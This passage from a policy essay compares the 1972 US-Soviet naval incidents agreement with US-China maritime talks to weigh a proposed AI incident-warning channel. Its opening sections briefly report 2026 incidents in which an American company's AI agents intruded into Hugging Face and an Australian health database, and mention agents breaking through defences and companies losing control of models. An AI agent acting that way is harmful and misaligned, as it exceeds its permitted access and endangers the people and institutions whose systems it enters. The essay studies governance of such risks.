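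The emergency plan and the executive order are better evidence of concern than the speeches, because they assign duties to government officials. But both are domestic measures, and they show that each government fears what AI might do inside its own borders. The navies had a different fear. American destroyers endangered Soviet trawlers, and the American navy could remove that danger by ordering its captains to keep clear. A Chinese official who worries about a Chinese company losing control of its model needs the company to have better controls, which does not require Washington's cooperation.

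The two governments need each other only for harm that crosses the border or that one of them may mistake for an attack by the other. The American lead in AI makes their positions unequal on such harm. The 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal both involved agents from an American company. The United States has more companies working at the frontier, and people around the world use their services, so more of the accidents that spread abroad are likely to begin there. If so, Washington would send Beijing more warnings through a channel than it received, so China would gain more information and the United States would make more of the admissions.

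American officials could reasonably ask what they would get in return for sending warnings. One benefit is protection against being misunderstood. If an American system accidentally shuts down Chinese hospitals, the United States has a strong interest in China not mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that an incident involving software was an accident, and an established channel would make the message somewhat easier to believe. Both countries are exposed to this misunderstanding, whichever company causes it. But the benefit is rare and hard to picture beforehand, while officials would feel the embarrassment of each warning at once.

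China's wish to catch up weakens its interest differently. A government that thinks it is behind may accept more risk to close the gap, and may suspect that its rival's talk of safety is meant to slow it down. Trump's talk of winning after the Shenzhen meeting can only strengthen that suspicion. But China's exposure to harm from its own systems grows as they improve, so catching up would make the two countries' positions more alike.

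Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complicate the comparison further. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Developers cannot recall published weights or see how people use them. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Beijing may know no more about the attack than Washington does, and so have nothing to report. Notices about stolen weights would also make sense mainly for private models. The United States could therefore be quite exposed to Chinese models and still receive few warnings about them. Beijing has some reason to care, because the same models can harm Chinese hospitals, but a channel between governments is poorly suited to solving the problem.

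The naval case suggests that the two sides don't need the roughly equal perceptions of risk that Elmgren and Koh look for. Washington and Beijing would not have to be equally worried if each expected to lose more without the channel than it could gain by withholding it. Elmgren and Koh still have good reason to want symmetry at the start, when the side that cares less can demand concessions. Their channel is also easier to join because it is voluntary and designed to give neither side an advantage.

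### What a warning gives away

That last condition is hard to meet. Horowitz points out that even informal agreements about military AI may require governments to reveal what their systems can do, or may help a rival make its own systems more reliable and so more effective. He expects the United States to be especially cautious because Americans worry that China could overtake them.

Naval complaints seldom had this drawback. When an American delegation showed a film of a dangerous pass, the Soviets learned little beyond where their own aircraft had been and perhaps something about American cameras. If the Soviets then trained their pilots to keep a safer distance, American sailors were better off. It is hard to think of a case in which safer Soviet conduct at sea made the Soviet Navy much more dangerous in war.

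A more reliable weapon is more dangerous in war. Suppose an autonomous Chinese boat rams an American one because its software mistakes a wake for open water. An honest explanation at a review would tell the Americans about a weakness they could exploit. If the American engineers then described how they had fixed the same fault, China would get a better boat. Each navy might prefer to say only that it had corrected a technical problem, and the other side would learn little.

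Horowitz suggests starting with measures like permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more powerful, so sharing the idea gives a rival little advantage. He admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be. Many improvements that make an AI system safer, such as getting it to follow instructions more exactly, also make it more useful.

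The problem is smaller for civilian incidents, because a victim needs less information than an engineer who wants to copy the system. To stop an intruder, a Chinese hospital group has to know which machines are affected, how to recognise the activity and what will block it, but not how the company trained the model. A warning that an agent had broken through a particular defence would still reveal that capability to Beijing, and for an unreleased model that might be the most valuable fact in the message.

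Notifying another government of an incident reveals less when the details are already public. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and METR published reports that described the agents' behaviour in detail, so a confidential notice to Beijing by then would have revealed little more. A notice reveals the most when an incident involves a secret model and nobody outside the company has noticed it. The other government is also least likely to discover these incidents for itself.

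This burden falls more heavily on the leader than on the follower, who gains more from what he learns. By contrast, the two navies shared the benefit of their agreement, since a rule that protected American spy ships protected Soviet ones in the same way. If Washington alone had to explain its most advanced systems, officials would probably cut the notices down until they were safe to send but not very useful to receive. It would be better for both sides to agree on limits beforehand than for each official to invent them under pressure. A form with a few fixed questions about effects and countermeasures would give the receiver information to act on and leave out the model's design.

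### States that have no seat

In February 1971 Nixon ordered officials to consider the interests of America's allies and "other significant third countries", according to the National Security Council. None of those countries took part in the talks. For most of them, being left out did not matter greatly, because the agreement dealt with encounters between American and Soviet forces, and a Norwegian or Turkish captain who met a Soviet destroyer was no worse off than before. Governments that wanted the same rules could ask Moscow for them, and eleven other NATO members eventually did.

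A country's exposure to AI incidents does not depend on whether it builds advanced models. Australia plays little part in the rivalry between the United States and China, yet an American company's agent entered an Australian health database. Hospitals and power companies in dozens of countries run software from American or Chinese developers. The two-party channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would leave these countries out at first, though it could add more countries later.

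Exposure to harm gave the Soviet Union influence because it could expose the Americans to harm in return. A country with no advanced AI companies can suffer harm without being able to cause any, so neither leading power has to restrain itself for that country's sake. Some governments can apply pressure in other ways. The European Union can require reports from companies that want to sell to Europeans, and an American ally can ask Washington for the same warnings that Beijing gets. Poorer states without a large market or an alliance have much less to bargain with. Washington and Beijing could agree that when either notifies the other of an incident in a third country, it will send that country the same technical facts at the same time. This would add one recipient to each notice, and that country would not need to join the talks.

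## The same rules between the United States and China

China has far more to bargain with than such states, and it has had an agreement with the United States on safety at sea and in the air since 1998. American and Chinese crews meet in much the same ways as American and Soviet crews did, but under different circumstances, so comparing the two cases tests which conditions mattered for the 1972 agreement. The comparison is also relevant to AI because the American and Chinese governments are now setting up an AI incident channel.

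### An agreement to hold meetings

The U.S. and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The text, reproduced in full in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), has no rules of conduct for ships or aircraft. Under it, the two ministries are to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations on what their forces do at sea. An admiral or general leads each delegation to an annual meeting of two or three days, specialists meet in working groups, and either side can propose a special meeting. The parties keep the details private and publish only an agreed summary.

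This is close to the annual review of the 1972 agreement, but without the list of forbidden acts that gave the American and Soviet navies specific complaints to raise. The meetings are also easier to limit or skip. The parties set each agenda by consensus, so either can keep a subject off it, and a party that cannot take part need only say so in writing. In 1980 Cifrino warned that the Soviets might call a postponed review a breach, but that warning would carry much less weight under the MMCA.

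The two sides also wanted different things from the meetings. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans mainly wanted procedures to keep ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions. A commentary translated in Watching America's *US Return to Asia* (2012) described the agreement's first thirteen years as "stagnation".

### Two incidents off Hainan

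On 1 April 2001, in good weather, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island without clearance, and China held its crew for eleven days. The American ambassador secured their release with a letter saying the president was "sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing, though Washington insisted it was not admitting fault. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals had gone unanswered.

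In *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College, Griffiths (2010) blames the collision on the Chinese pilot's error but lists ways an agreement like the 1972 one might have helped. The Americans could not understand the Chinese pilot's hand signals, so agreed radio frequencies and codes would have made communication easier. Neither side's headquarters could send the other an urgent message. Griffiths says the two militaries also had no forum afterwards to discuss the collision candidly. He notes that the accusations against the American pilot seem to have come from Chinese diplomats, and he thinks officers could easily have settled the facts in private.

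The critic, Raul Pedrozo, who was a legal adviser to investigations under the MMCA, is only partly right about the forum. His own paper in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), records a special meeting in Guam that September and a working group in Beijing in December. The third annual meeting followed in April 2002, and the U.S. Office of International Information Programs (2002) announced that the two sides had "identified common ground and remaining differences". These meetings took place although, by Redden and Saunders's account, the collision had interrupted military contacts for more than a year. The MMCA did give officers a place to meet, but there is no sign that anyone there admitted a mistake as the Soviet admirals did.

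The second incident took place on 8 March 2009, when five Chinese vessels approached the USNS Impeccable, a surveillance ship towing an underwater listening cable south of Hainan. They were a naval intelligence ship, two patrol ships from civilian agencies and two small cargo ships. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable and then stopped in front of the Impeccable, which had to make an emergency stop. Griffiths adds that the Chinese lit up its bridge at night and that a military aircraft flew low over the ship. A Soviet warship that lit up an American ship's bridge would have broken the 1972 agreement.

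Griffiths contrasts this with the Black Sea ramming of 1988. Both governments had given deliberate orders then too, but the captains could talk to each other, and in his account the frank discussion at the next annual review helped the governments settle the underlying dispute. The contrast is useful for understanding the aftermath but less persuasive about safety, since the Soviet frigates hit their targets and the Chinese vessels did not.

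### Enough rules, and a reason to break them

Redden and Saunders asked in 2012 why such incidents continued when the two countries already had ways to prevent them, and concluded that the rules were good enough. At sea, the collision regulations, the MMCA and the regional code for unplanned encounters overlapped and covered most situations. In the air, no universal written rules governed meetings between military aircraft, but pilots customarily flew with "due regard" for each other's safety. Most Chinese interceptions of American aircraft were safe, so Chinese crews evidently knew how to behave safely and sometimes chose not to.

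The reason was a dispute over the exclusive economic zone, the sea within 200 nautical miles of a country's coast. The coastal state controls the fish and minerals there, but the United States and most other countries hold that foreign forces may sail, fly and collect intelligence in the zone. China regards such surveillance as illegal and hostile, and it harassed the missions to make them so risky and burdensome that the Americans would reduce them. Redden and Saunders call this tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. When Americans appealed to a shared concern for the safety of crews, one Chinese officer replied that his side cared about that too, but "we care about national security more".

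Pedrozo's account of who carried out the harassment supports this reading. After China passed a law on surveying in 2002, its oceanographic agency took over much of the work from the navy. When Beijing began to base its case on fishing and environmental rights in 2006 and 2007, fisheries patrols took over. Civilian ships followed in 2009. If aggressive captains had been acting on their own, the types of ships involved probably would not have changed along with the government's legal arguments.

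Redden and Saunders then compared the situation with the three factors that they think produced the 1972 agreement.

The United States and China feared escalation much less than the United States and the Soviet Union had. American and Soviet ships harassed each other around the world under the threat of nuclear war, and a clash in one sea could provoke a response in another. American and Chinese forces had fewer and less severe incidents, nearly all of them close to China. Chinese leaders and officers tended to think the risk was small and that they could control it. The Americans worried more, which made the risk useful to China.

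The two sides' surveillance also differed. Unlike the Soviet Union by 1970, China in 2012 had no intelligence patrols off the American coasts to protect. A promise not to interfere with surveillance would have protected American missions and given China little in return.

The United States and China had more trade, joint exercises and personal contact than the United States and the Soviet Union ever had, but most observers thought US-Chinese competition was growing faster than cooperation. During détente in the early 1970s, US-Soviet relations were poor but improving. Beijing also wanted a good political climate before it would deal with contentious military questions, whereas the Americans had learned in the Cold War to work on practical questions despite political quarrels.

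Redden and Saunders also found that Chinese admirals gained public support and money by confronting American ships, whereas Soviet admirals had gained standing at home from an agreement with the Americans. China depended heavily on merchant shipping, since trade came to about 73 per cent of its output in 2006–2008 and ships carried most of it. But in practice this dependence put no pressure on Beijing to restrain its navy, because the United States defends freedom of navigation and did not harass Chinese merchant ships. Redden and Saunders considered the possibility of Washington threatening to do so, but warned that this would damage the rules the Americans wanted China to respect.

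The study is weakest on Chinese thinking, which it infers from official statements, patterns of behaviour and conversations. It concedes that China may not have had a single view of the risks. It also expected some of the conditions to change over the next ten to fifteen years, as China's navy grew and operated further from home. That period ends between 2022 and 2027, so later events partly test its argument.

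### Pedrozo's case against copying the 1972 agreement

After these incidents, several people called for an American agreement with China modelled on the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. They included Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Mark Valencia, whose list of that agreement's merits Chai used. Pedrozo, who had worked in the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, raised six objections to the idea in 2012, some of which hold up better today than others.

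Pedrozo argued that China's navy was not comparable to the Soviet Navy and that an agreement would flatter it. China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote, but it has since commissioned three. He was right that Chinese officers would care about status. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, the Chinese military scholar Zhou (2015) welcomed the way a later set of rules put the two militaries in some sense on equal terms, although China's lagged well behind. However, Winkler lists the Soviet Navy's pride in its American connection among its reasons for protecting the 1972 agreement. The status that Pedrozo saw as a drawback may also have helped the 1972 agreement last.

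His weakest objection is that the 1972 agreement belonged to the Cold War. Griffiths points out that Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements with Russia in 1993 and 1994, after the Cold War ended.

The strongest objection concerns the law of the sea. Washington and Beijing want opposite things in China's exclusive economic zone, whereas Washington and Moscow both wanted their fleets to go where they liked, which helped them settle the Black Sea dispute in 1989. Pedrozo expected Beijing to use negotiations to demand fixed distances, as the Soviets had, and then to gradually push American ships and aircraft out. Griffiths had already partly answered this in 2010, arguing that such agreements do not try to resolve political disputes and are most useful when governments order their ships to confront each other. The 1972 agreement did leave a dispute over territorial waters unsettled,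 but that dispute affected a narrow belt of sea. The American and Soviet navies met mostly outside that belt, while American and Chinese forces meet mostly inside the disputed zone.

Pedrozo also argued that China broke its promises, including a 2001 understanding with Japan about giving notice of marine research. An agreement that each side enforces for itself requires little trust, but both sides must gain from restraint, and according to Redden and Saunders's evidence, China did not. Pedrozo was right in 2012 that a navy-to-navy agreement would miss patrol ships and fishing boats. A new agreement could address this only by making each government responsible for every vessel it directs.

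The last objection to a new agreement was that existing rules were enough. Asked about such an agreement, Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, replied "We have one", meaning the collision regulations. Redden and Saunders also thought the existing rules were enough, while Griffiths thought the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) was too weak. The two governments soon wrote new rules.

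### Rules of behaviour and a long silence

Xi had suggested confidence-building measures to Obama in June 2013. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea, and Washington called the interception "dangerous, unsafe and unprofessional". Officers and officials then negotiated in five week-long meetings over eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. The defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air on 10 November, two days before the presidents announced them. As in 1972, a summit provided a deadline. The opening of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the collision regulations, the MMCA and the regional code.

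The rules are non-binding. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) notes that crews should follow the 2015 supplement on aircraft "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive away a reconnaissance aircraft could read that as permission to disregard the rules. The Diplomat's *The US China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the rules a step forward but unlikely to prevent some future incidents, because the underlying disagreement remained.

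Even so, from 2014 the two militaries had both main parts of the 1972 agreement, a set of rules and a regular meeting to review them. Shugart's proposal to cover uncrewed systems would build on those rules. But China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, as UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports. The American and Soviet navies never went nearly so long without a review in the early 1980s, despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner, and their 1985 meeting was only six months late.

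During the gap, in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why foreign ships and aircraft came so close to China and told their governments to "mind your own business" (Yeo 2023, *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'*). The Soviet delegates of 1972 had accepted that American ships would go on watching theirs. Li objected to the ships' presence, and rules about how ships manoeuvre cannot settle that objection.

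The two sides have met twice a year since 2024. The first talks were about unsafe and aggressive incidents (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). In November 2024, navy and air force officers from both countries met in Qingdao to prevent "unintended escalation" (Sim, *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*).

When the working group met in Shanghai in April 2025, it assessed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 rules and discussed ways to improve safety. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) also reports the Chinese complaint that American reconnaissance, surveys and exercises near China invited miscalculation. The talks in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026 were similar. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described discussions "between operators" about reducing unsafe encounters.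 The Chinese navy agreed that communication helped front-line troops act professionally, but in its public statement, published in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), it also opposed "close-in reconnaissance".

The latest meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The delegations again reviewed the 2014 rules and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The two militaries have restored a routine, but they did so while relations were improving, and the routine has not yet been through another crisis over Taiwan.

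It is harder to tell whether encounters have become safer. Newsmax's *Chinese Fighters Flew Risky Maneuvers Near Taiwan Jets* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, says that China has significantly reduced aggressive interceptions of American aircraft in recent years but still targets American allies. In December 2025, Chinese aircraft locked weapons radar onto Japanese aircraft and fired flares at a Philippine patrol, and on December 29 a Chinese fighter fired flares at a Taiwanese F-16. The article gives no counts or dates for the decline in interceptions of American aircraft, so it can't show whether the decline began before the talks resumed.

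If it is real, the talks may have contributed to it, but so may the better political climate or a Chinese decision to put pressure on weaker neighbours instead. People familiar with the December incidents suggested to the *Financial Times* that Xi's purges might be disrupting the chain of command. A breakdown in discipline would probably have endangered American aircraft too, so the difference in treatment looks more like a deliberate choice.

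### The five conditions compared

| Condition | Between the United States and China | What its absence seems to have caused |
|---|---|---|
| Shared professional culture | Partly present: naval officers and pilots share it, but many of the civilian crews used for harassment do not | Probably little on its own |
| Narrow technical scope | Partly present: the texts are narrow, but the meetings often are not | Arguments about surveillance and Taiwan took time from work on procedures |
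| Enforcement by the parties | Partly present: both sides can record incidents, and have reviewed agreed rules since 2014 | Few signs of admitted fault, and no meetings at all from August 2022 to April 2024 |
| Little political attention | Partly present: routine meetings are obscure, but serious incidents are not | The 2001 collision became a public quarrel over an apology |
| Equal exposure to harm | Absent in 2001 and 2009, perhaps partly present now | China could gain more from harassment than it expected to lose |

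The strongest evidence about professional culture comes from the Gulf of Aden, where American and Chinese ships worked together against pirates. Redden and Saunders describe those encounters as cooperative and professional, while other Chinese vessels were harassing American ships near Hainan during the same period. China may have chosen its best captains for distant voyages, but training alone cannot explain so large a difference. Chinese forces behaved as their government wanted in each place.

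The 1972 agreement's narrow scope protected it by leaving out disputes that the navies could avoid. Between the United States and China, the dispute left out is the one that causes the incidents. Pedrozo complains that Chinese delegates repeatedly used MMCA meetings to object to American arms sales to Taiwan and military activity in the exclusive economic zone. To the Chinese side, discussing safe distances without discussing why the aircraft were there must have seemed to concede the main point. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command now says that the talks are "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement". This is the 1972 approach, but only the United States seems to have fully accepted it.

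The MMCA record gives weaker support to the usual explanation that low public attention protected the 1972 agreement. The MMCA meetings are confidential and few people have heard of them, yet China cancelled them in 2022. Obscurity could protect the Soviet reviews from politicians who wanted a visible gesture, but Beijing knew that Washington valued the MMCA meetings, so cancelling them sent a message to American officials whether or not the public noticed.

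Exposure explains the most, because it explains why the other conditions did not produce restraint. The repeated game can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Each navy originally got 3 from mutual restraint, 1 from mutual harassment and 5 from a single breach. A government that wants the surveillance to end might get only 2 from restraint, because the flights continue, and 1.5 from mutual harassment, because it has few such missions of its own to lose. It would then gain 3 at once from a breach and lose at most 2 later, so it would have reason to harass even if the other side filmed every incident. Better cameras and more cordial meetings would not change that result, but a larger Chinese navy could, because it would have more ships of its own to protect far from home.

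### How far two cases can go

The Soviet and Chinese cases differ in far more than five ways, and the important differences occur together. In 2001 China was less exposed than the Soviet Union had been, but it also had a legal dispute over its coastal waters, a weaker navy and a different view of how political and military talks should relate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. A country with similar exposure but no dispute over its coastal waters would be a better test.

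The agreements also differed in content and legal force. Until 2014 the MMCA provided for consultation but had no rules of its own, so the 2001 and 2009 incidents do not show that Chinese crews would have ignored binding rules like those of 1972. The defence ministries signed the later rules, which are non-binding, whereas the 1972 agreement bound the two governments.

The timing of the comparison may also mislead. Redden and Saunders compared the naval balance in 2012 to that of the early 1960s, when Washington and Moscow had no agreement and would not want one for years. If they were right, the MMCA's first decade should be compared with the Soviet Union before 1972, and China may only now be reaching the stage at which the Soviets signed. The apparent fall in interceptions of American aircraft fits that idea, but the evidence for it is one news report without figures.

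Finally, the American and Chinese record is a failure only by some measures. The two countries' incidents have killed far fewer people and destroyed far fewer ships and aircraft than those between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Redden and Saunders doubted that the incidents were a major problem. They thought the greater danger was a future collision that killed many people, and the MMCA has not yet had to deal with one.
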